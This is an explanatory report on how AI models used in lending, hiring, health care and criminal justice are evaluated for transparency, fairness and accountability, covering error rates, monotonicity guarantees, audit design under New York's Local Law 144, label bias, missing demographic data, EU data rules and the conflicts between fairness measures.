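# Evaluating AI models for transparency, fairness and accountability: methods and limits

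## What these evaluations test and what a guarantee would be

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data, not from rules its developers wrote out one by one. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, and employers use them to rank candidates. Language models, which produce text in reply to text, now do some of the same sorting. Because nobody wrote the rules down, people can't tell from the code whether a model treats women and men alike, or why it rejected a particular person, so they have to test it. Evaluation for transparency, fairness and accountability is the part of that testing that examines how a model treats the people it assesses, and whether anyone can explain its results and answer for them.

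### Where evaluation falls in a model's life

Singer, Brecker and Sunyaev (2024), in *From Guidelines to Practice*, reviewed 39 research articles on trustworthy AI and sorted the techniques into four stages of development. In the first stage, staff collect, clean and label data. In the second, they train a model and select among versions of it. In the third, they evaluate the model on the training data and on new data, and in the fourth they put it to use and monitor it. Fairness measures and explanation methods fall mostly in the third stage, while documentation runs through all four. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, divided the same process into design, development and deployment and placed evaluation within development, but the difference matters little. In the evaluation stage, testers examine a finished model after training and before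 or between releases.

Much of the checking happens between training and release, for practical reasons. Before training, a reviewer can inspect the data and notice, for example, that it contains few applicants over sixty, but cannot learn how that will affect the model's decisions. After release, reviewers can observe those decisions, but by then the bank has refused loans to real people. Between the two, a tester can run ten thousand invented applications through the model in an afternoon without affecting anyone's loan. The organisation can also still decide not to release the model if the results are bad.

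The EU's AI Act also requires testing before release for "high-risk" systems, which include those used for credit scoring and sorting job applications. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, providers may test these systems at any time during development, but must do so before placing them on the market or putting them into service. This duty does not apply yet. A 2026 amendment moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028.

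Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) object in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that even a flawless test before release covers only one point in time, while a system's inputs change and users put it to uses nobody anticipated. They also object that the usual test covers only the model and not how it is used, including who acts on the score, with what oversight, and on which population. Both objections seem right as arguments against treating the evaluation stage as sufficient, but they give no reason to skip it.

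### Transparency, fairness and accountability

Transparency concerns what an organisation discloses about a system and what it can explain about the system's outputs. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, defines it as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people interacting with it, whether or not they know they are. The chapter distinguishes transparency from explainability and interpretability. For a refused borrower, transparency covers what happened (a model scored the application, using certain fields), explainability covers how the model got from the fields to the score, and interpretability covers why it gave that score and what the score means for the borrower. A reader can test disclosure by checking whether a document exists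 and what it covers, but testing whether an explanation is true requires experiments on the model.

Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences between groups in treatment or outcome. Treatment differs when two applicants who match in every relevant respect get different scores because one is a woman. Outcomes differ when a bank approves one group far more often than another, even if no one looked at group membership. A tester can measure the size of a difference, but someone else has to judge whether it is justified. For example, a lender that refuses more people from a poorer group may or may not have a justification that a court would accept. Fairness also involves more than balanced numbers. NIST gives the example of a system whose predictions are fairly even across demographic groups but which people with disabilities cannot use.

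Accountability is the most loosely used of the three words. Kowald and colleagues take it to mean, roughly, knowing who is responsible for a system's decisions. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a stricter definition from the study of government, describing a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In lending, the actor would be the bank and the forum might be a financial regulator. If a bank publishes a long description of its model but no regulator is entitled to question it, the bank is transparent but not yet accountable under this definition.

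Scholars have disputed whether consequences belong in the definition. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the same scheme to AI, with loan decisions among its examples, and says plainly that there is no accountability without a sanction. Bovens agrees that sanctions must be possible, though a forum need not use them, but prefers the milder word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress without being able to formally punish anyone. The definition has carried over to language models with little change. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on these models, requires an actor, a forum, standards, a process for explanation, and implications for the actor, and all five must be present for the accountability relation to exist.

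A tester therefore cannot establish accountability by examining the model alone. The tester can check whether the bank recorded each decision, whether the bank knows which version of the model made it, and whether a named person is responsible for explaining it. These conditions make it possible for someone to answer for a decision, but institutions outside the test determine whether anyone must.

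The three properties are related, but a system can have one without having all three. NIST holds that accountability presupposes transparency, which is plausible because a regulator cannot judge a system it cannot examine. But a transparent system can still be unfair. For example, a bank could document in full detail how its model disadvantages a group.

Some writers also distinguish "responsible AI" from "trustworthy AI". *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) uses "responsible AI" to mean ethical and legal use with auditability, accountability and liability, and "trustworthy AI" to mean the wider programme that adds technical requirements such as robustness. Papakonstantinou and colleagues instead call an organisation's internal process "responsible" and reserve "trustworthy" for real-world outcomes that outsiders can verify.

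### Counting right and wrong predictions

Most fairness tests start from a count of a model's errors. Imagine a model that flags loan applicants who are likely to default, and suppose that the bank later learns what all of them did. A "positive" is a flagged applicant, so in this setting a positive is bad news for the person concerned. For 1,000 applicants the count might come out like this:

| | Defaults | Repays | Total |
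|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the applicant | 70 true positives | 90 false positives | 160 |
| Model does not flag | 30 false negatives | 810 true negatives | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group that actually has the outcome, 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The true positive rate is the share of real defaulters whom the model flags, 70 of 100, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of reliable borrowers whom it flags by mistake, 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged applicants who default, 70 of 160, or 44%. The other 90 flagged applicants, more than half, would have repaid.

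Overall accuracy doesn't show most of this. The model classifies 880 of 1,000 applicants correctly, while a useless model that flagged nobody would classify 900 correctly. The two kinds of error also harm different parties, since a false positive denies a reliable borrower a loan and a false negative loses the bank money.

Precision depends on the base rate, even when the error rates stay the same. If 20% of a second group of 1,000 default, and the model keeps its true positive rate of 70% and its false positive rate of 10%, it flags 140 defaulters and 80 reliable borrowers, and precision rises to 64%. The model errs at the same rates in both groups, but a flagged member of the second group is much more likely to default than a flagged member of the first. Whether that is unfair depends on which of these numbers one thinks should be equal across groups, and the formulas for fairness differ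 on this.

### Three grades of assurance

Suppose a bank wants to promise that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score, where a higher score means a better risk. Write *f*(*t*, *z*) for the score of an applicant with income *t* and other details *z*. Under the definition that *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (Chen and Ye, 2022) uses for credit models, *f* is monotone in income if *f*(*t*, *z*) ≤ *f*(*t*′, *z*) whenever *t* ≤ *t*′, for every possible *z*. Some ways of backing the bank's promise are much stronger than others.

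An evaluation result is the weakest support for a claim about how a model behaves. For example, a tester raises the income on 3,000 applicants' forms, changes nothing else, reruns the model and finds that no score fell. This result covers only those 3,000 pairs of forms, run on one version of the model on one day. By itself, it does not rule out that a higher income would lower another applicant's score.

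A statistical bound also covers applicants who were not tested. If the tester drew the 3,000 at random from the population that the model will serve, the clean result limits how common the fault can be. Let *p* be the true share of applicants whose score would fall under this test. The chance of drawing 3,000 in a row without finding one is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 0.1%. Among a million applicants, that still allows nearly a thousand wrongly ordered scores. The bound no longer holds if next year's applicants come from a different population, or if the income changes that matter in practice are unlike the ones in the test.

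*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) shows in simulations how much the choice of test cases matters. The models scored borrowers' exposure over time, such as how heavily they were drawing on their credit. More exposure should never lower the risk score, which is the opposite direction from the income example. In one setting, an ordinary neural network broke this rule on 9.5% of randomly chosen pairs and on 40.7% of pairs found by deliberately searching for failures. A bound based on the random pairs would have given the bank no information about applicants who resemble those in the harder pairs.

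An architectural guarantee, by contrast, rules out a fault through the way the system is built. One way to get such a guarantee is by composition. The developer first computes features from the application that never fall as income rises. A second component, restricted so that its output never falls when a feature rises, then combines them into a score. Raising income therefore cannot lower the score of any applicant, including those no tester thought of. In a neural network, the developer can impose this restriction by allowing no negative weights and using only activation functions that never decrease.

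Tan tested models of each sort on 128,724 ordered pairs. Models with the rule built in broke it on none of the pairs, while unconstrained models broke it on 38.5% to 40.4%. Models whose training penalised violations without excluding them still broke it on 34.5% to 35.6%, though a heavier penalty might have lowered that rate at the expense of some accuracy. The zero is itself an evaluation result. The guarantee comes from the proof, and the clean test checks that the code matches the proof. The guarantee also applies after retraining, since retraining under the same restriction can only produce another monotone score, whereas the 3,000 clean pairs don't establish anything certain about the retrained version.

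This is ordinary practice in lending. A companion paper, Tan's *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026), calls monotone boosting the de facto standard in credit modelling. Monotone boosting adds up many small decision trees under such a restriction. In *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?*, Chen and Ye (2023) write that without monotonicity even the most accurate model "will not be accepted".

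An architectural guarantee covers only the property as stated. The income rule holds the other details fixed, so an applicant's score may still fall when they take a better-paid job, because their time with the current employer drops to zero. The rule may also apply to a derived feature instead of the raw input. If the model uses the growth in income since last year, a score that rises with growth will be lower the higher last year's income was. Chen and Ye found that, in a model that was monotone in each count of late payments, a borrower with a newly missed payment could have improved their score by waiting another month, because the debt would have moved into the class of longer delays. Preventing this requires a further constraint that compares the classes with each other.

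The same caution applies to the best-known guarantee in fairness, which comes from withholding the protected field. If the bank never gives the model an applicant's race, two applications that differ only in that field must receive the same score, and no test is needed to establish this. But the guarantee does not cover other fields that are correlated with race. Suppose that 80% of one group and 20% of another live in the north of a city, that everyone else lives in the south, and that the model approves 70% of northern applicants and 40% of southern ones. It then approves 64% of the first group and 46% of the second without having read anyone's race. Even the narrow guarantee is hard to obtain with a language model that reads whole CVs, because a name, a school or a club membership in the text can carry the same information, and there may be no single field to remove.

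## Choosing the claim, the people and the data to test

The claim "the model is fair" cannot be tested until someone says what result would count against it. Sellers of hiring software have often made such claims. For *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) read the websites of 19 companies that sold algorithmic assessments of job applicants. Sixteen mentioned bias, but only seven discussed unequal outcomes or legal compliance in their own products, and three named a numerical rule. One of the others, Knockri, called its AI "unbiased because of its full spectrum database".

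### A claim that can fail

An evaluator has to replace a general statement about a model with a claim that specifies the decision, the people compared, the measure, the threshold, the population and the date. For a program that screens CVs, the claim might read: *Version 4.1 of the screener, with the cut-off at 70 points, advanced women to interview at at least 0.8 times the rate for men, among all complete applications for sales jobs in New York received from January to June 2026.* If 450 of 1,500 men (30%) advanced, the claim is true only if at least 288 of 1,200 women (24%) did.

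| Part | In this claim | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Advancing to interview, version 4.1, cut-off at 70 | Citing the result for a later version, another cut-off or final job offers |
| People | Women and men | Conclusions about race, age or disability, or about Black women in particular |
| Measure | Ratio of the two selection rates | Conclusions about whether the screener picks good employees |
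| Threshold | At least 0.8 | Deciding afterwards that 0.75 is close enough |
| Population | All complete applications for sales jobs in New York | Extending the result to engineers or to Chicago, or dropping inconvenient applicants |
| Date | January to June 2026 | Treating the result as a promise about next year's applicants |

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring method harms the group.

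Published audits often don't fully state the claim they test. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly "bias audit" with impact ratios. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 of these audits and could not identify the job in 62% of them. Without version numbers, they also couldn't tell whether a change in the ratios from one year to the next came from a change in the tool. The accounting firm PwC published a more specific audit, which covers 95,715 application records from 1 June 2025 to 6 April 2026. It discloses that it excluded incomplete applications and those flagged for manual review, so readers can ask whether the flagged applicants differed from the rest.

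The evaluator should write the claim down before seeing any results. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways to abuse the freedom to choose it afterward: searching through many groups under one measure, and switching between measures. Searching through many groups can mislead even an honest tester. Someone who makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one, even if the model treats everyone alike. A dishonest tester can run all 20 and publish only the flattering results.

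### What the model predicts

A developer has to choose a target, the quantity the model learns to predict, and a label, the recorded value that stands for it in each past case. For a hiring screener, the target might be "a good employee" and the label a manager's rating, a sales figure or the time the person stayed. Raghavan and colleagues found that vendors generally left this choice to the client. They warn that managers' ratings can be biased against minorities, in which case an accurate model reproduces the bias.

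The best-known example comes from US health care, where health systems use commercial software to find patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that one widely used tool gave Black patients the same scores as considerably healthier White patients. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, above which the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than White patients with the same scores.

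The tool predicted patients' medical costs for the following year, which the developer took as a measure of need. It did not use race. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicted cost correctly would underestimate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in cost, including obstacles to reaching a doctor, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

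Tests against the recorded label did not show this. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. More patients or a finer statistical test would not have helped, because the label understated Black patients' needs just as the score did. Comparing selection rates would have made White patients look like the disadvantaged group. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so the tool selected them at roughly 1.6 times the rate of White patients, a gap large enough to fail the four-fifths rule.

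To measure how the gap in health affected selection, the researchers simulated removing it. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Separately, they trained new models that differed only in their target, which had a smaller effect. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was less accurate on cost, and its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, against 16.5% for the total-cost model. Many retellings, including *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda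 and Ruiu, 2026), mistakenly attribute the simulation's larger rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

Obermeyer and colleagues also checked whether doctors corrected the scores, since doctors helped decide who joined the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a prediction target that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

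Cost was a plausible choice because the programme existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten such tools by how well they predicted cost. Any other label would have had faults too. A count of diagnoses, for example, misses undiagnosed illnesses. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) calls the general problem label bias, meaning that the label differs systematically from the outcome people care about. The practical defence is to compare the scores with a second measure of the same aim that the developer did not train on, as the researchers did with laboratory results. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a formal check of whether a model predicts the wrong quantity, to run alongside the fairness test. If a model fails this check, the developer needs to reconsider the target, even if the fairness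 test found no differences between groups.

### Which groups, and how the tester knows who is in them

Local Law 144 requires results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not cover age, disability or pregnancy, and Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the categories the law requires.

Testing combinations of race and sex matters because separate results for each can hide a difference. Suppose four equally large groups apply, and a screener advances 60% of White women and Black men but 40% of White men and Black women. The overall rate is then 50% for women, men, Black applicants and White applicants. The impact ratios for sex and race are both 1, yet Black women advance at only two-thirds the rate of White women.

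Finer groups are also smaller, so their results are less reliable. If 8 of 20 applicants in a group advance and the best-placed group advances at 50%, the impact ratio is 0.8. Two fewer successes would reduce it to 0.6. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) recommends working out the smallest difference that a test could detect in a group of a given size. If the test finds no difference, that is only weak evidence against a smaller one. New York's rules allow auditors to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so many audits give no ratio for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants. This avoids publishing unreliable ratios, but those audits don't check how the tool treats these applicants.

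Group data usually come from self-reports, which evaluators must still decide how to code. Obermeyer and colleagues counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, whatever else the person reported. Many people do not answer. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) describes an audit whose analysis by race covered less than 25% of the applications, and notes that people may hesitate to answer when they don't know how an employer will use the information. Of the audits Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants.

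A tester can calculate how much the missing group data could change the results. Let *n* be the known applicants in a group, *s* those of them who advanced, and *x* the applicants of unknown group. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between *s*/(*n* + *x*), if none of them advanced, and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), if all did. For example, if 90 of a group's 200 known applicants advanced, and the group with the highest reported rate advanced at 50%, the reported impact ratio is 0.9. With 100 unknown applicants, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27. When Gerchick and colleagues applied these bounds to the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else,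 the figure fell to 28%, still a lot of uncertainty for audits that mostly reported ratios above 0.8.

The alternative is to infer group membership, typically from surnames and addresses. Suppose census tables show that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and that a district houses 0.3% of all Black residents but only 0.1% of all White residents. If surname and address are unrelated within each group, then by Bayes's rule a person with that surname in that district has a 75% chance of being Black (0.5 × 0.3 divided by the sum of 0.5 × 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.1). A tester who counts all such people as Black will misclassify about one in four.

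Errors like this tend to make differences look smaller. Suppose two equally large groups advance at 60% and 40%, a ratio of 0.67, and the tester puts a random quarter of each in the wrong group. The measured rates become 55% and 45%, and the ratio rises to 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. In practice, the errors are not random. The method is most likely to misclassify Black applicants who live in mostly White districts, and a model that uses addresses may treat them differently from other Black applicants, so the errors can make the difference look smaller or larger. The audit criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) require the evidence to identify and justify the method of inference. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) lists nine disclosures that an institution can make without collecting more demographic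 data, including the rule for dropping small groups.

### The law on collecting sensitive data

A company must record its applicants' ethnicity to measure whether its model treats ethnic groups differently, but someone could leak those records or use them to discriminate. European data protection law gives priority to preventing these harms and restricts the use of "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so in Europe a test by sex raises fewer legal problems than a test by ethnicity.

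Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Act's original exception for bias detection covered only the providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a wider one, Article 4a, in force since July 2026. It extends the permission to companies and public bodies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The preamble gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences. For these added groups, the possible bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The article does not oblige them to look for bias.

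The data must be "strictly necessary" for the purpose. According to the law firm Cooley, the European Commission had proposed a looser test, but lawmakers restored the strict one. An organisation must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must pseudonymise and secure the sensitive data, control and document access to them, and keep them from other parties. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed them.

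Two of these conditions could hinder good testing. The ban on access by other parties may force an outside auditor to rely on the company's own calculations. The duty to delete may prevent a tester from running the next version of the model on the same people, which would be the clearest way to see whether an update made things worse. Still, a European employer that wants to test a screener by ethnicity now has a legal basis under the Act that it previously lacked.

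### Which records to test on

The standard test data are held-out records, which the developer did not use in training. Obermeyer and colleagues trained their experimental models on two-thirds of their data and reported results only for the remaining third. This guards against a model that has merely fitted the quirks of its training cases, but not against a bad label, because the held-out records contain the same label.

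A more serious problem is that many records show outcomes only for people who had already been selected. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court cannot learn whether a defendant it detained would have returned for trial. The paper also reports that in lending, tests on approved applicants have misrepresented how accurate and fair models are for applicants as a whole.

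For example, suppose two groups of loan applicants each include 900 people who would repay. Loan officers approved 800 of these people in the first group but only 400 in the second. A new model wrongly flags 5% of those the officers approved and 30% of those they rejected, whose credit histories are less familiar. The bank has repayment records only for the applicants it approved, so it measures a false positive rate of 5% in both groups. Among all applicants who would repay, the rate is 7.8% in the first group and 18.9% in the second.

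Selection rates can be calculated without the missing outcomes, since they depend only on the model's decisions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore sets them aside and focuses on measures that need outcomes, using a second model to fill in the missing ones. That model has to learn from the people who were accepted, so it may be least reliable for people unlike them. A bank can get better evidence by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, though some of those loans will go bad. Relying on selection rates alone is cheaper but leaves a lot out. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), which describes an attempt to automate audits under the New York law, warns that equal rates do not confirm that a model assesses qualifications accurately.

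A third option is to invent applications, which lets a tester include as many members of a small group as the test needs without exposing anyone's private data. These synthetic cases show how the model responds to particular inputs, but not what share of real applicants it will select, because the tester chose the mix of cases. New York's rules allow "test data" in place of historical records when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives missing demographic information as another possible reason. Some auditors have interpreted this permission very loosely. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results had no evident connection with the tool. Historical records can also mislead, for instance when an auditor pools records from several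 employers and jobs.

### Who sets the threshold

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum, so employers and their auditors decide what ratio is acceptable. Gerchick and colleagues collected published audits and found that one auditor stated whether tools had "passed", even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

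Developers have a reasonable argument for setting the threshold themselves, although they also profit if their model passes. They know how clients use the scores and the consequences of each kind of error, and a ratio that suits hiring may make little sense for medical screening.

A regulator can set the same fixed threshold for all competitors before anyone has seen a result, but companies then aim for that number. In the study by Raghavan and colleagues, all the vendors that made concrete claims about removing bias relied on equal outcomes and the four-fifths rule. US guidelines only require an employer to show that a test predicts job performance if the test has unequal results, so a vendor that meets the ratio spares its clients that work. The ratio also ignores sample size. If 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women advance, the ratio is 0.84 and passes, although chance is very unlikely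 to produce such a gap. If 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women advance, the ratio is 0.7 and fails, although chance could easily produce that gap. *Fair Enough?* (2023) notes that some approaches use statistical significance instead, and asks what justifies calling a difference small enough. Significance doesn't answer that question, because even a trivial gap is significant in a large enough sample.

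The people whom the model assesses should also have a say, because they bear its mistakes. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to influence a system's objectives before deployment, and they note that the EU's rules on impact assessments encourage such participation only "where appropriate". Regulators also cannot assume that the largest gap is the one people mind most. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) treats this as an open question and asks participants which cases matter to them. However, affected people disagree among themselves. A borrower who repays may want stricter screening, which keeps interest rates down, while an applicant with a thin credit history may want looser screening, so someone still has to decide between them.

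A legal minimum seems the best protection against a developer that evaluates its own work. Affected people can probably contribute more to choosing the target than to deciding whether the ratio should be 0.8 or 0.85. In the health-care case, no threshold would have helped, because the tool did well on both predicted cost and selection rates. Patients who had struggled to get an appointment might well have asked why the hospital was using past spending to measure how ill they were.

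## Measuring differences between groups

After settling the claim, the people and the records, an evaluator still has to choose which rates to compare, because a model can treat two groups equally on one rate and very unequally on another. Suppose a model selects job applicants for interview, and the company knows which of 1,000 past applicants were qualified. Here a positive is good for the applicant, whereas in the earlier loan example it was bad.

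| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants | 300 | 120 |
| True positives (qualified, selected) | 240 | 96 |
| False negatives (qualified, rejected) | 60 | 24 |
| False positives (unqualified, selected) | 60 | 56 |
| True negatives (unqualified, rejected) | 240 | 224 |

The base rate, the share of applicants who are qualified, is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

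### What each measure compares

In the formulas below, *Y* = 1 means that an applicant is qualified and *Ŷ* = 1 means that the model selects the applicant. P(*Ŷ* = 1 | A) is the share of group A that the model selects, and P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, A) is the share of group A's qualified members that the model selects.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, P(*Ŷ* = 1 | A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | B). It is relevant to the complaint that one group gets fewer interviews than expected from its number of applicants. The impact ratio, P(*Ŷ* = 1 | B) / P(*Ŷ* = 1 | A), where A is the group with the highest selection rate, measures how far a model falls short of parity.

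A qualified applicant may instead object that the model rejects qualified candidates from her group more often than those from other groups. Equal opportunity addresses this by requiring equal true positive rates, P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, B). Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, B), so that the model doesn't select unqualified candidates from one group more often than those from the other. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed both criteria in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).

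Predictive parity requires equal precision across groups, P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, B). Complaints about unequal precision often come from the people who use the model. If its recommendations are less reliable for one group, recruiters may start to discount them for everyone in that group, including qualified candidates.

| Measure | Requirement | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
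|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Demographic parity | 300/600 = 50% | 152/400 = 38% | No, impact ratio 0.76 |
| True positive rate | Equal opportunity | 240/300 = 80% | 96/120 = 80% | Yes |
| False positive rate | Equalized odds, together with the true positive rate | 60/300 = 20% | 56/280 = 20% | Yes |
| Precision | Predictive parity | 240/300 = 80% | 96/152 = 63% | No |

The model satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity and predictive parity. Its vendor and a critic could both quote correct figures, with the vendor citing the equal error rates and the critic citing the impact ratio.

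Calibration extends predictive parity to models that give a score *S* between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. It requires that P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, B) = *s* for every score *s*, so that a score means the same thing in both groups. Suppose the screening model gives 0.8 to everyone it selects and 0.2 to everyone else. In group A these scores are exactly right, since 80% of the selected applicants and 20% of the rejected ones (60 of 300) are qualified. In group B only 63% of the selected applicants and about 10% of the rejected ones (24 of 248) are qualified, so both scores are too high.

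Each measure can also give a good result for a bad model. The company could achieve demographic parity by interviewing 200 members of group B at random, but it would then reject half of that group's qualified applicants and only 20% of group A's. Calibration has a similar weakness, as Corbett-Davies and Goel explain in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). A lender that scores everyone by their neighbourhood's average default rate can be calibrated for every group while ignoring the income and payment history that would identify reliable borrowers in poor districts.

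The measures that use *Y* also inherit any bias in the label, but demographic parity does not. The impact ratio, however, depends on whether the evaluator counts selections or rejections. If a model selects 98% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity, although members of the second group are five times as likely to be rejected. If it selects 2% and 1.5%, the ratio is 0.75, although the rates differ by only half a percentage point. Publishing the selection rates with the ratio lets readers see both the relative and absolute differences.

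### Why the measures conflict

The model's equal error rates and unequal precision are connected. Consider a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The model produces TPR × *p* × *N* true positives, where TPR is the true positive rate. For each true positive there are (1 − precision)/precision false positives, by the definition of precision. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − *p*) × *N* unqualified people gives the false positive rate, FPR:

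FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

For group A this comes to 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B to 0.43 × 0.58 × 0.8 = 0.2. If two groups have different base rates, the first factor differs, so another term in the equation must differ too. The only exceptions are degenerate or unrealistic models that either find no qualified people or never select an unqualified person.

Suppose the developer improves the model for group B until its precision is also 80%, while it still selects 80% of the qualified members. The false positive rate in group B must then fall to 8.6%, or 24 people out of 280, against 20% in group A. The model would also select only 120 members of group B instead of 152, which lowers the impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.60. Predictive parity would therefore violate equalized odds and move the model further from demographic parity.

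Chouldechova published this formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), after a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Judges in some US courts see the score when they decide whether to release someone before trial. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. They reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as medium or high risk. These percentages are false positive rates, and a positive again counts against the person.

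Northpointe, the company behind the score, defended it with a different measure. *COMPAS Risk Scales* (Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, 2016) argues that a given rating predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. This roughly matches ProPublica's own counts, in which 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the White defendants rated medium or high risk went on to reoffend. The recorded base rates were about 51% and 39%. With those base rates, the formula gives false positive rates of 44% and 27% even if COMPAS had had the same precision (61%) and true positive rate (65%) for both groups.

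ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly but defined fairness differently. ProPublica wanted defendants who would not reoffend to face the same risk of a wrong rating in every group, while Northpointe wanted a given rating to correspond to the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. However, both measured reoffending by new arrests, so unequal policing could have distorted the base rates.

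Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for the truly positive members of both groups, and the same average score for the truly negative members.

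The proof uses the fact that a calibrated group's average score equals its base rate, *p*. If *x* is the average score of the qualified members and *y* that of the unqualified, then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to *p*/(1 − *p*) = *y*/(1 − *x*). Two groups with the same *x* and *y* must therefore have the same *p*, unless prediction is perfect (*x* = 1 and *y* = 0). In the screening model, correcting group B's scores from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.63 and 0.10 calibrates the model for both groups, but qualified applicants then have an average score of 0.68 in group A and only 0.52 in group B.

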